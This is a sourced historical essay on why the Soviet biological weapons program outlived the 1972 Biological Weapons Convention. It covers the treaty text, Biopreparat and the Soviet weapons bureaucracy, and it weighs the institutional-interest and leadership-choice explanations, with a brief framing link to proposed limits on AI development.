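# Why the Soviet biological weapons program outlived the treaty that banned it, and what that implies for limits on AI

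## The treaty, the Soviet weapons bureaucracy and Biopreparat

The Soviet biological weapons program, which made weapons from disease-causing organisms, began in 1928, ran until at least 1992, and became the largest of its kind in any country. It was illegal for most of its last two decades. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans developing, producing, stockpiling and acquiring such weapons. The Soviet Union was also one of the treaty's three official custodians, along with the United States and Britain.

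On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up its offensive biological weapons program, and in 1971 and 1972 the Americans destroyed their stocks and began converting the plants. Moscow had opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons but changed its position in 1971. Leitenberg (2014) writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Central Committee of the Communist Party approved a massive expansion of the Soviet program at the end of that year. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, places the decision between 1969 and 1971. On either dating, the Soviet government was expanding the program at about the time its diplomats were settling the text of the treaty that would ban it.

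Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that the government set up in the early 1970s. Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union from 1985, cut missiles and tanks over his generals' objections, but the biological program was still running when he left office. Historians disagree about why it survived. Some emphasize the institutions that depended on it, others a deliberate decision by Soviet leaders to cheat, and others the lack of any way to check compliance with the treaty. The answer matters for any agreement that asks governments to stop work that their own laboratories want to do and outsiders can hardly see, a description that partly fits proposals to limit AI development.

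### What the treaty forbids

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of biological weapons, so a country could make and store them without breaking it. Article I of the BWC, reproduced in *Biological Weapons Convention* by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, commits each member never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" weapons, equipment or delivery systems designed to use biological agents for hostile purposes. The same ban covers the agents themselves, in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes".

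That wording does not list banned organisms or set a limit in grams. A laboratory may grow a dangerous bacterium to make a vaccine, but growing the same culture in the same vessel for a weapon breaks the treaty. Quantity helps to tell the two apart, since vaccine work does not require a warehouse full of bacteria, but at laboratory scale the distinction depends almost entirely on intent. The treaty also does not list research among the activities it bans. A government can study how an organism causes disease, for defense, until that study becomes development, and the treaty does not define when that happens.

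The treaty text began as a British proposal. On 10 July 1969, four months before Nixon's announcement, the minister Fred Mulley told Parliament that he had just tabled a draft in Geneva that would ban the use, production and possession of biological agents (Hansard, *chemical and biological warfare*). The Soviet side answered with its own version on 30 March 1971. *Communist Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971) lists nine sponsors, two of them republics of the Soviet Union. After negotiation between the superpowers, the United States and the Soviet bloc submitted separate drafts on 5 August 1971 that were identical apart from the title (editor's note in Office of the Historian, *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-2, Documents on Arms Control, 1969-1972*).

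Accounts differ slightly on what was dropped from the British draft. Leitenberg names a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification by inspectors. The British minister Joseph Godber, in a written answer in Hansard (1971), said the main differences were that the British draft had expressly prohibited use and had let the UN Secretary-General investigate complaints of use. Godber was defending a compromise that he wanted the General Assembly to endorse, so he had good reason to keep the list of losses short.

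In a letter to the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office (1969) denied that Britain was offering a verification system. Its official wrote that proper verification was out of the question and that Britain preferred an unverified ban to no ban. Britain had instead proposed a way to investigate complaints. If a country complained that somebody had used biological weapons against it, an investigation would follow, and no member of the Security Council could veto it. A complaint about secret production would go to the Security Council, where a veto was possible, and the official conceded that even if an investigation was approved, investigators might arrive after the evidence was gone. He still thought it easier to check a specific charge about a specific place than to establish that nobody was doing anything illegal anywhere.

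So the British draft never contained routine inspections like those in later arms treaties. A Soviet plant could have been investigated only after a complaint, and only if Moscow did not block it. Losing the production procedure therefore mattered less than Leitenberg's phrase suggests, but losing the research ban may have mattered more, because so much of the later Soviet program took place in research institutes. Under the final treaty, a member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto.

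The same letter shows which countries the drafters had in mind. The official did not expect the superpowers to use biological weapons against each other, because they had more effective means of mutual destruction. He worried that countries without nuclear weapons might take an interest in a "poor man's bomb", and he wanted Washington and Moscow in the treaty mainly because the others would not sign without them.

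### Who decided on Soviet weapons

The Politburo, the small committee of top party leaders, had supreme formal authority over everything, including weapons, but in practice it left most military questions to others. The evidence comes largely from interviews with former Soviet planners that the American analyst John Hines and his colleagues held between 1990 and 1993, and on which Zilinskas relies. Colonel-General Andrian Danilevich, a senior strategist on the General Staff, told Hines that Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader until 1982, disliked thinking about military matters and let his defense minister define what the forces needed. Vitaly Tsygichko, an analyst at an Academy of Sciences institute, said much the same and added that the military also defined the threat, so the people who asked for weapons also told the leadership how dangerous the enemy was. Both men were looking back after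 the Cold War, mainly at nuclear forces, but they agreed even though one was an officer and the other a civilian.

The Defense Council ranked between the Politburo and the military. It was smaller than the Politburo, and the party's general secretary chaired it in the 1980s. According to *Military Industrial Commission*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the council had overall control of the defense industry. The Council of Ministers, the formal government, had only nominal control over the industrial ministries' military work.

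The General Staff was the planning and command body of the armed forces. It set most military requirements and worked out what kind of war the country should prepare for. Its directorates, the Defense Ministry and the separate services together had well over forty research institutes.

The Military-Industrial Commission, known by its Russian initials VPK, dealt with the factories. Its members were officials from the defense-industry ministries, the Defense Ministry and Gosplan, the state planning agency. It reviewed whether industry could build proposed weapons, approved timetables from research to production, and settled matters between ministries. This last job was large because nine ministries mainly made weapons or their components and, by 1989, according to FAS figures, directed thousands of plants, at least 450 military research and development organizations and around fifty major design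 bureaus.

The party kept its own watch on weapons work through the Defense Industry Department of the Central Committee, whose overseers could be men who had built the kinds of weapons they oversaw. Vitaly Katayev, for example, spent eighteen years as an aircraft and missile engineer before he joined the department in 1974. *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* (Porfirenko, 2007) describes his job there as "curator" for the creation and production of submarine-launched missiles. He followed particular weapons through the factories and design bureaus and rose to deputy head of the department.

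The idea for a new submarine missile, for example, typically came from the navy or from a design bureau under the Ministry of General Machine Building, which made strategic missiles. It was often a response to something the Americans had built. The General Staff decided whether the forces needed the missile and what it had to do. The VPK then examined whether industry could produce it, divided the work among the ministries that would supply the hull fittings, electronics and engines, and set a timetable. An official like Katayev tracked the project for the Central Committee and dealt with the party committees in the factories. The political leadership formally approved systems this important, normally in a joint decree of the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers that bound all the ministries. If the military accepted the missile after testing, the ministry received an order for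 series production and the VPK monitored deliveries. By the time production began, hundreds of officials in rival organizations had handled the paperwork and been given some chance to object to the cost.

These bodies and their institutes made up the Soviet weapons complex. Separate bodies handled arms control, though many of the same people sat on them. The Big Five, a senior commission attached to the Politburo, settled Soviet negotiating positions, and a working group below it did the drafting. Porfirenko lists the working group's members as the Defense Ministry, the Foreign Ministry, the KGB, the VPK and the Central Committee's departments for defense and foreign relations, and notes that thirty to forty people attended its meetings. Katayev helped organize the group.

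The upper level's May 1990 report to Gorbachev on the strategic arms treaty gives a sense of the balance of interests. It carried seven names. Two were Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, and Alexander Yakovlev, a reformer close to Gorbachev. The other five were the head of the KGB, the defense minister, the chairman of the VPK, and Lev Zaikov and Oleg Baklanov, two party secretaries responsible for the defense industry. CNA, an American research organization, treats the two-level system as a model for involving all the interested agencies in arms control, and finds nothing like it in today's Russia. That praise is fair with regard to coordination, but the system also meant that a diplomat who wanted to give up a weapon had to argue the case with the people who ordered it and the people who built it.

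### Biopreparat and the ministries

The Soviet weapons bureaucracy handled biological weapons differently from missiles. None of the nine defense-industry ministries had any experience with modern biotechnology. Zilinskas concludes that many of the organizations that normally took part in weapons decisions, including the Defense Industry Department and the VPK, had no say in the decision to expand the program. The VPK later took on such a large role in running the program that Zilinskas and Leitenberg, in their joint history, judged that role crucial to the program's survival.

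A small unit ran the military side. The 7th Directorate of the General Staff had managed biological weapons since the 1950s under Yefim Smirnov, an army doctor and former minister of health. In 1973 the 15th Directorate replaced it, and Smirnov stayed in charge until he retired in 1985. Zilinskas cites two founding documents, which are a Defense Ministry decree of 11 January 1973 and a Central Committee decision of 25 June. If he has the dates right, the ministry acted five months before the party formally decided.

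The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons program more secret than its nuclear weapons, because nuclear weapons were legal. Officials needed a special permit, called F clearance, to learn about the expanded program, and in the early years very few had one. Even inside the General Staff, most officers probably did not know that the program was growing.

A top-secret 1971 edict created Biopreparat. It appeared to be a branch of the Soviet microbiological industry, which made medicines and feed supplements, but it answered to the 15th Directorate. Its institutes did research and development, and some of its plants provided what Soviet planners called mobilization capacity. These plants were ready to start producing weapons on order, so the country did not need a large stockpile in peacetime. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight such plants across the program.

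Biopreparat was the largest of the program's four main components. The Defense Ministry had its own, older institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk. The Agriculture Ministry worked on weapons against livestock and crops. The Health Ministry contributed facilities, and institutes of the Academy of Sciences supplied expertise. The division mattered later because foreign visitors eventually got into Biopreparat's sites but never properly into the Defense Ministry's.

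Leitenberg gives a total of 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities across the four components, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Other tallies put about 45 sites under Biopreparat alone and another eight or so under the Agriculture Ministry, which would bring the total past 50 even without the military institutes. Much of the gap is probably because some people count standby plants and supporting workshops and others don't.

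Estimates of staff are less reliable. The most common figure comes from Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, who put the whole program at about 60,000 people at its height, roughly half of them in Biopreparat. Other published figures for Biopreparat go up to about 40,000. No personnel records are available to settle the question, and it is not obvious who should be counted. At the large virus institute at Koltsovo in Siberia, about 30 of some 4,200 employees held F clearance. The rest also worked at a weapons institute, but many would have been cleaners, animal keepers or scientists on civilian projects.

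The main dates, most of them from Leitenberg, run as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 November 1969 | Nixon ends the American offensive program |
| Late 1971 | The Soviet Central Committee approves the expansion |
| 10 April 1972 | The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain sign the BWC |
| 1973 | The 15th Directorate takes over the military side of the program |
| 26 March 1975 | The BWC enters into force |
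| 1979 | Anthrax escapes from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and causes an outbreak |
| November 1986 | The Politburo is discussing the program under the label "special problems" |
| October 1989 | Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat institute director, defects to Britain |
| May 1990 | The American and British ambassadors raise the program with Moscow |
| September 1992 | Russia, the United States and Britain issue the Trilateral Statement, which promises visits to former weapons sites |
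| 1996 | Talks on carrying out those visits end without result |

### What the evidence is

Most of what outsiders know comes from people who worked in Biopreparat. Pasechnik was the first to talk, and British and American officials questioned him at length. Alibek followed in 1992, went to the United States and later published a memoir. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist who stayed in Russia, also wrote a memoir. Over about ten years, Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed roughly a dozen former scientists from the program and dozens of other people for their history. It came out in 2012 and remains the fullest account. Their research was difficult because Russia has made it a crime to disclose information about the old program, according to a notice of the book, FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

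These witnesses describe institutes, budgets, colleagues and daily routine well, but they are much weaker on why Moscow acted as it did. Zilinskas points out that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn how the leadership made decisions about biological weapons. They learned most of what they report on that subject from military colleagues, during joint work or in relaxed moments. Some of their more dramatic claims have not held up either. Alibek described a plan to put biological weapons on intercontinental missiles, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that no such system was ever completed or tested.

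Documents are scarce, apart from the papers Katayev kept from his years at the Central Committee. The Hoover Institution at Stanford acquired them in 2002, in twenty boxes of reports, drafts, diaries and minutes. The register lists several items on biological weapons, a number of them filed under chemical weapons talks. They include a January 1990 note on the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, a draft letter from Shevardnadze to the American secretary of state about the Soviet program, and a July 1991 reply to the American president. Papers of this kind are the best evidence there is on the Gorbachev years, because they were written at the time for use inside the government rather than later for a memoir. They may still be untruthful, since an official who misled the Politburo would have done it in a memorandum like these.

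Katayev's papers are limited by his job. He was a missile specialist who worked on arms control, so he kept what crossed his desk in negotiations. The Central Committee documents that Leitenberg uses run from 1986 to 1992, and so begin some fifteen years after the decision to expand. Nothing comparable has come out for the Brezhnev period. The files of the General Staff and the 15th Directorate, where one would look for the military's reasons, any war plans, and a record of who proposed what to whom, remain closed. American intelligence does little to fill the gap. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, quoted by FAS, called the reporting from the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value".

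The sources disagree even on fairly simple facts. Zilinskas dates Pasechnik's defection to March 1989, while Leitenberg dates it to late October. October is the usual date, and it fits better with the months of questioning before the Western protest. Leitenberg puts that protest in mid-March 1990, but Katayev's papers include notes of a meeting with both ambassadors on 14 May. Zilinskas is also inconsistent on the larger question of who decided to expand the program. He argues at one point that the Politburo delegated the decision to the General Staff and at another that the Politburo made it.

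The silence about the program extended to the interviews that Hines and his colleagues conducted with senior planners and analysts. Several of them spoke frankly about nuclear strategy and Brezhnev's failings, and some of the interviews took place after Pasechnik had told the British about the program. Yet Zilinskas found that neither volume of the results contains the words "biology" or "biological".

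## The view that interested institutions created the program and kept it alive

In his 2014 testimony to Congress, Leitenberg attributed the Soviet biological weapons program's survival after the treaty to a small circle of senior scientists in the Academy of Sciences, the 15th Directorate of the General Staff, and senior officials of the VPK. The scientists gained laboratories, the directorate gained a mission, and the VPK gained more projects to coordinate. On this view, the program survived mainly because influential people depended on it, whatever the weapons' military value.

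The case for this view is strongest if one starts in the late 1960s, when the program nearly ended. Domaradskij said that the work had become desultory and so unproductive that the military command considered closing it down. Most senior defense officials had come to believe that nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary. Yet within a few years the small program was growing into the largest in the world. Zilinskas credits the chemist Yuri Ovchinnikov and General Yefim Smirnov with the change.

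### Ovchinnikov and the money for biology

Soviet biology was then recovering from Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who used doctored data to promise Stalin enormous harvests. Stalin and his successor Nikita Khrushchev backed him, and for decades the state banned the teaching of genetics. Lysenko lost his protection when Khrushchev fell in 1964, but his followers kept senior posts in laboratories and institutes. In the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology. Some geneticists had survived by taking jobs under false pretences in physics and chemistry institutes whose directors despised Lysenko. The Institute of Molecular Genetics, later a leading research center, began as an offshoot of the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy. So some Soviet geneticists had learned that it was safer to work in physicists' institutes before anybody proposed a new biological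 weapons program.

Western laboratories, meanwhile, were beginning genetic engineering by learning to cut DNA and join pieces from different organisms. Ovchinnikov had many contacts in the West and probably heard about this early. He was a protein chemist, born in 1934, who also made a career in the Communist Party, which he joined at 28. The Academy made him a full member in 1970. Soon afterwards he was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, and he advised the VPK as well. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov feared the gap with the West would become impossible to close, and decided that the fastest way to get money was to tell the leadership what the new biology could do for the military.

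The central piece of evidence is a memorandum that no historian has seen. According to Pasechnik, the institute director who defected in 1989, Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 and argued that the country had to use modern biotechnology to develop biological weapons. He called the work vital to national defense and asked for a long commitment and large state resources, like those the nuclear program had received. Pasechnik had not read the memorandum either, but friends in the Academy had told him roughly what it contained. From how the Academy worked, Pasechnik inferred with certainty that Ovchinnikov could not have sent it without the backing of senior academicians, including the Academy's president, Mstislav Keldysh.

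At least one detail of the story was garbled in the retelling. Pasechnik said that Ovchinnikov took as his model a memorandum that a physicist had sent to Stalin in 1938, proposing a nuclear weapons program in secret cities. But nuclear fission was discovered only in the last weeks of 1938, and the best-known Soviet appeal of this kind, Georgy Flerov's letter to Stalin, dates from 1942. Pasechnik may have got only the year wrong. However, the story passed through several people, so other details may also have changed, and nobody can check them against the original.

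The most quoted line attributed to Ovchinnikov has even weaker support. He supposedly said that the Central Committee would give nothing for ten drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation comes from a 2005 interview with Sergei Popov, a former weapons scientist, more than thirty years after the decision and seventeen after Ovchinnikov's death. The *Wall Street Journal* had printed a variant in 1984, in which vaccines bring no attention and a virus counts as a great victory, so a version of the line was circulating while Ovchinnikov was alive. It could still be a joke of the kind scientists tell about a successful colleague, and Zilinskas himself says it may be apocryphal.

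There is better evidence that Ovchinnikov wanted to rebuild biology. The American geneticist Joshua Lederberg met him in Moscow in June 1985 and made a note of the conversation. Ovchinnikov claimed to have won Brezhnev's personal backing to modernize Soviet biology through molecular genetics, and Lederberg understood him to mean, fairly explicitly, recovering from the damage Lysenko had done. Ovchinnikov gave medicine and agriculture as his reasons. He would hardly have mentioned weapons to an American, so the note doesn't show how he made his case to Brezhnev, but it does confirm that he had access to Brezhnev and that motive.

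In a 2013 Russian interview, Vadim Ivanov, a later director of Ovchinnikov's institute, praised his former boss for convincing the leadership that serious work on "biosecurity" was needed. He said that three joint decrees of the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers followed, in 1973, 1981 and 1985. Five Academy institutes, including his own, were among the main bodies assigned to carry them out. Ivanov described all this as protection against threats, which is how Russian officials now describe the whole program. But he also remembered strong material and financial support, which he had no reason to invent.

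Nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed said Ovchinnikov did the most to win over the leadership. Several said that he had no personal interest in biological weapons and wanted political power and funds to hand out to scientists he favored. These witnesses were mostly researchers who knew the Academy's politics far better than the General Staff's, so retired generals might have named someone else. But civilian biology did gain support. In 1974, three years after the secret edict that set up Biopreparat, a second edict promoted the same science in medicine, agriculture and industry.

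### Smirnov and the doubters

Ovchinnikov could get a hearing from Brezhnev, but he still needed a military officer to ask for the weapons. Smirnov already ran military biology, and few Soviet doctors had his standing. During the Second World War he organized the evacuation of about 100,000 wounded soldiers from Kharkov in returning supply trains and trucks, and Stalin rewarded him with a decoration meant for generals. According to a Russian account of his life, Stalin later refused several requests from his police chief, Lavrenty Beria, to arrest Smirnov.

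Domaradskij described a faction in Smirnov's own ministry that, by the late 1960s, considered the biological program ineffective because it was not "solving problems", and saw no need for it now that the Soviet nuclear arsenal was growing. The American decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons, partly on the ground that they lacked military usefulness, may have strengthened the faction's case. Smirnov could reply that even if the old weapons had disappointed, the new science of genetic engineering would produce better ones, and that the Americans were probably working on them in secret.

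How Smirnov argued his case is unknown. Zilinskas reconstructs this part of the story from Smirnov's job, his medical training and the habits of the General Staff, and often hedges with "would have" and "likely". He is also inconsistent about how much resistance there was. In one place he writes that Smirnov had to win over senior officers who wanted to end the program, but in the summary he writes that there was "probably no opposition" in the General Staff or the VPK to acquiring new weapons through biotechnology. Both could be true if the officers who despised the old program liked the proposed new one, but Zilinskas does not say so.

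In his memoir, Domaradskij calls Smirnov "our apologist for biological warfare" and the chief ideologue of the field from the 1950s to the 1980s. Domaradskij had quarrelled with his superiors and had little affection for the program's leaders, but his description fits the dates. Smirnov was about 81 when he gave up the job. He had spent most of his postwar career on biological weapons, and officers who wanted to close the program were proposing to close his department.

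### The same pattern in missiles

Nobody has published minutes of a meeting at which Soviet leaders argued about biological weapons in 1971, but the record on missiles is better. Hines (1995), in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, concluded from interviews with former officials that the Soviet arms buildup happened mainly because the VPK, and particularly the weapons designers, wanted a steady flow of development and production work.

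The best account of a single decision comes from General Igor Illarionov, an aide to Dmitry Ustinov, then the party secretary for the defense industry. In July 1969 fifty or sixty ministers, generals, designers and academicians met in a forest clearing above Yalta to choose between two new intercontinental missiles. Andrei Grechko, the defense minister, wanted the one that carried six warheads. Ustinov and Keldysh wanted the other, which carried four but was more likely to survive a nuclear attack in its silo. During a break Brezhnev complained loudly to Grechko and Ustinov about the position they had put him in and asked why they had not settled the matter beforehand. Ustinov and Keldysh then wrote a decision that put both missiles into production. Illarionov, who had sided with Ustinov, thought the compromise had badly hurt the economy and blamed Brezhnev's reluctance to quarrel with his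 closest friends.

Katayev, the Central Committee official who later took his papers with him, told Hines that such habits led the country to build more missiles than it needed. Aleksandr Makarov, the director of a huge missile plant, once asked Ustinov, by then the defense minister, to take a few dozen more missiles. Ustinov asked what he was supposed to do with them. Makarov replied, "how will I feed the working class?", and Ustinov took the missiles. The country accumulated eight full sets of some naval missiles, though Katayev reckoned that one and a half would have been plenty. When he reported this to his superiors in the Defense Industry Department, they told him not to concern himself with it. Another official repeatedly proposed cutting the number of missile types to two or three, but Ustinov refused because he was worried about unemployment.

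The appointment of Ustinov, who had spent his life managing arms production, as defense minister in 1976 removed one of the few obstacles. General Makhmut Gareev of the General Staff said of the change that the armed forces had "been taken over by the enemy". *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, by Savranskaya and Blanton, quotes his remark from another record of the interviews. Also in 1976, with Ustinov's approval, the directorate that ordered weapons moved out of the General Staff. The VPK began to receive funds directly, and the services had to ask it or the ministry for money.

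Historians of arms control most often use the example of the SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit targets all over Western Europe. Katayev told Hines that the Soviet government had no real structure for important political-military decisions and that three or four people made them: the defense minister, the party secretary for the defense industry, the chairman of the VPK and a further Central Committee secretary, whom Hines took to be the general secretary. The foreign minister was more likely to take part when a question touched on doctrine or negotiations. Katayev called it thoughtless to deploy the SS-20 in the European part of the country. NATO responded with Pershing missiles, and the Soviet Union later had to destroy the SS-20s at great cost.

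Savranskaya and Blanton, also drawing on Katayev, go further and say that a troika made the decision below the political level, with no expert input and under heavy pressure from the missile design bureaus and factories. In the interview that Hines published, Katayev describes pressure from factories as a general habit of the system and does not connect it to this missile in particular. The factories may well have pushed for the SS-20, but the generals also had a use for it. Gelii Batenin, who had served on the General Staff, said that it was accurate and hard to destroy, and so gave cover for a conventional offensive deep into Western Europe. Hines treats it as a real advance and an exception to the usual copying of American designs. But the group that made the decision was so small, and so close to production, that its members could ignore how NATO would respond.

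These interviews have some weaknesses as evidence. Many of the subjects disliked tape recorders, particularly in the first two years, so parts of the record rest on notes or the interviewer's memory, according to OSD Net Assessment's *The Crowded Path to Unlimited Soviet Arsenals*, the Pentagon's copy of the transcripts and summaries. The General Staff officers had a strong motive to blame industry for waste. Katayev, besides being interviewed, helped Hines identify who had mattered in Soviet decisions and arranged some of the other interviews, so the finished study's agreement with him about the power of the defense industry partly reflects his own influence on it.

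The dates also limit how far the missile evidence applies to biology. Sergei Akhromeyev, later chief of the General Staff, said that Brezhnev stopped working altogether after a heart attack in 1976, and that the Politburo spent its meetings approving papers it had not examined. This helps explain why nobody in the Kremlin stopped the biological program in the late 1970s, but not why it expanded in 1971. Brezhnev may have been weak and eager to please then, but he was still well enough to hold summits and chair arguments about missiles.

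Keldysh is the closest link between the two stories. Hines found that Brezhnev depended on him on questions of strategy, so much that Keldysh sat on the Politburo's arms control commission in the 1970s and Brezhnev did not. Pasechnik guessed that Keldysh backed Ovchinnikov's memorandum. If he was right, the proposal had the support of the scientist whose advice on weapons Brezhnev trusted most, but nothing in the interviews connects Keldysh with biological weapons.

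### How the program created its defenders

The usual version of the argument, in which a strong lobby gets the weapon it wants, does not explain how this program began. Missiles had a powerful industry behind them long before 1969, but in 1971 no defense-industry ministry had a stake in biotechnology, and the VPK became important to the program only after the expansion had begun. The people running the old biological program had military institutes and a small directorate, but Zilinskas doubts that they had much influence on major decisions.

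The institutional explanation works much better if the lobby formed after the program was created. Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had no industry behind them, but they had access to Brezhnev and a general's rank. In the Soviet system, that could be enough to start a program. Once officials knew that Brezhnev favored something, they told each other that "there is an opinion" and carried it out without asking whether it was sensible.

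The government funded the program through secret decrees, which hid it from the kind of officials who could object to the cost of a missile. A finance official or sceptical general who had never heard of the program could not argue for spending the money elsewhere. The secrecy probably protected the program more than lobbying did, at least in its first years.

The money paid for institutes, and the institutes needed directors, department heads and a steady supply of young scientists. Existing bodies also joined in, including Ovchinnikov's own institute. The people who wanted the weapons also gained a say in the science. From 1975 Smirnov, the general in charge of germ warfare, sat on a council for molecular biology and genetics attached to the microbiological industry, the civilian industry that served as Biopreparat's cover. Soviet biologists who wanted to do modern genetics now had good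 reason to stay on friendly terms with him.

Working in the program could also bring privileges and rapid promotion. Katayev said that the defense industry offered better pay in kind and privileges than other employers, absorbed the best technical talent, and eventually took on a life of its own. Alibek recounts in his memoir that he joined Biopreparat in 1975 as a young army doctor, was running a large plant in Kazakhstan in his early thirties, and had become the organization's first deputy director by 1988. He probably could not have risen as fast in any civilian branch of Soviet medicine. Domaradskij came to despise some of his superiors but stayed for well over a decade. Both men had a stake in Biopreparat whether or not they were enthusiastic about biological warfare. To address doubts about the purpose of the work, the KGB held compulsory briefings that told staff the Americans were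 doing the same thing, though some of the scientists found these crude.

By the 1980s, unlike in 1971, the program had institute directors who would lose their institutes if it ended, officers whose posts existed only because of it, and VPK officials who had organized the work and could vouch for it. These people could also outlast the founders. Smirnov retired in 1985 and Ovchinnikov died in February 1988, but the program carried on. In January 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, the military officials in charge were advising Boris Yeltsin to continue it.

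The absence of a lobby in 1971 therefore weakens the claim that interested institutions created the program, but supports the claim that they kept it alive. It suggests that the program began with two well-placed men and a leader willing to listen, more than with institutions. The start also looks avoidable, because a refusal in 1971 would have disappointed some academicians and left an elderly general with a shrinking directorate, while a refusal fifteen years later would have threatened dozens of facilities and the livelihoods of thousands of people, many of whom knew secrets that the government badly wanted to keep.

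Ovchinnikov's wish to rescue Soviet biology explains why he wanted laboratories, sequencing work and foreign equipment, but it does not explain the standby plants. Those plants did nothing for molecular genetics, and Leitenberg says they could together have begun producing thousands of tons within a year of an order. Somebody wanted them for a war. If the scientists were playing the military card, as Zilinskas puts it, the military took their argument seriously. The 1974 edict is also awkward for this view, because it shows that only three years later the leadership was willing to support civilian biotechnology openly. Perhaps the weapons program had made that support possible, or perhaps Ovchinnikov had never needed the weapons as much as he thought.

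The American program is a more serious difficulty for this view, because it had a large constituency of its own. According to a US Army report to Congress, cited by Zilinskas, the Army had placed 288 contracts with 73 educational institutions and another 440 with 181 industrial firms. Plants, careers and generals were tied to the program as well, and Nixon closed it anyway. Interested institutions can make a program hard to stop, but a head of government who wants to stop it may still be able to. The Soviet program's defenders also needed approval from the top, however hard they pressed. The Central Committee and the Council of Ministers issued decrees supporting the work in 1973, and again in 1981 and 1985, long after Ovchinnikov had made his pitch.

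## The view that the leadership chose to cheat

The rival explanation also starts from those decrees, and it treats the violation as state policy. On this view, Brezhnev and his colleagues wanted biological weapons for the country's security, signed the treaty knowing they would break it, and left the institutions to carry out the order. In this version, Ovchinnikov and Smirnov still made their proposal, but it suited what the leaders already wanted.

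### What the leaders approved

Leitenberg is definite that the Central Committee decided on the expansion "precisely at the end of 1971". Soviet diplomats had already agreed on the treaty text with the Americans by then, so if he has the date right, the expansion was not a commitment made before the text was agreed.

Zilinskas, who gives dates for the decision ranging from 1969 to 1972, mostly attributes it to people below the top political leadership. He calls the General Staff "the ultimate arbiter" of decisions about advanced military technology, and infers from the Politburo's usual deference to the military that it probably deferred here too. But he also presents evidence that Brezhnev had taken a personal interest in biotechnology.

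The two accounts are largely compatible, because in Brezhnev's system officers and academicians could draft a Central Committee decision that the leaders then approved with little discussion. Leitenberg was telling Congress what the Soviet state had done, so the formal approval mattered most, while Zilinskas wanted to know how officials had arrived at it. The accounts still leave different impressions of how much Brezhnev understood. No available document shows whether he deliberately chose to build weapons that his diplomats were negotiating to ban, or approved a plan for military biotechnology without thinking much about the treaty.

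In a third version, the decision came later still. Alibek and Handelman (1999) write in *Biohazard* that Ovchinnikov approached the Defense Ministry in 1972 and joined a state commission on the military uses of genetic engineering, and that Brezhnev launched the program by secret decree in 1973. Alibek only joined Biopreparat in 1975, so his account of these events is secondhand. But the first of the three joint decrees that Ivanov remembered also dates from 1973, so the witnesses may be describing different steps. The leaders could have approved the expansion in principle in 1971, when they created Biopreparat, and a detailed plan two years later. If so, the violation is harder to excuse, because the government would have approved the program once before signing the treaty, again after signing it, and twice more, in 1981 and 1985, when the treaty was in force.

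Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, described an earlier decree, a top-secret order of 17 August 1967 from the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers. It reviewed the evidence of a large and successful American chemical and biological program and called for Soviet preparations to match. Garthoff, a former American intelligence analyst, never obtained the text, though he found an entry for it in the index to the closed Central Committee files. Zilinskas cites the decree to support his claim that the Soviet program was drifting in the late 1960s, but it seems to be evidence against that claim, because the leadership had committed itself, at least on paper, about three years before Ovchinnikov is supposed to have written his memorandum. It is unclear how much of that commitment was biological, since the decree also covered chemical weapons, which had a far larger industry behind them.

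### Reasons for wanting the weapons

The most commonly cited motive is fear of falling behind the United States. Danilevich, the General Staff strategist, remembered the early 1970s as a struggle for superiority in which the Soviet Union still lagged in missile quality, multiple warheads, nuclear command and naval systems. Other planners told Hines that Soviet weapons development was mostly a reaction to American work and often an imitation of it. In Alibek and Handelman's account, the generals of 1972 did not much like biological weapons and preferred weapons that exploded, but even the sceptics could not accept being behind the West in anything.

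Leitenberg notes that almost every line of research in the Soviet program after 1972 had a visible forerunner in the American program before 1969. Soviet scientists were therefore catching up with a program that the United States had already ended.

Soviet leaders also worried about China, whose troops had fought theirs on the border in 1969. Danilevich said that the General Staff held three exercises in the Far East for every one in the west. During the border crisis, Soviet officials told Americans that Moscow might eventually have to destroy China's nuclear arsenal. Zilinskas suggests that biological weapons appealed to planners who faced a very large population across a 4,300-kilometer border, against which nuclear weapons could be inefficient and politically risky. This may help to explain the original decision, but it explains the later ones less well. By Zilinskas's own account, the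 General Staff was increasingly confident by the late 1970s that it had the upper hand over China, yet the program continued.

Brezhnev supposedly told a Politburo meeting in 1971 that communists would have to "string along with the capitalists for a while" to get their credits and technology. Meanwhile the country would continue its massive military programs, and by the mid-1980s it could return to a more aggressive foreign policy. Zilinskas thinks a biological program built on Western science would have fitted this plan well. He takes the quotation from an article by Gus Weiss, an American official, on a CIA website, and gives no Soviet record of the meeting. The quotation also doesn't mention biology. Even if Brezhnev used those words, he was defending détente to colleagues who disliked it, so he had reason to sound tough.

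### What the weapons were for

The leadership explanation is weakest on the program's military purpose, which a deliberate security policy should have had. Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked every former weapons scientist they interviewed how the military meant to use the weapons, but got only secondhand answers.

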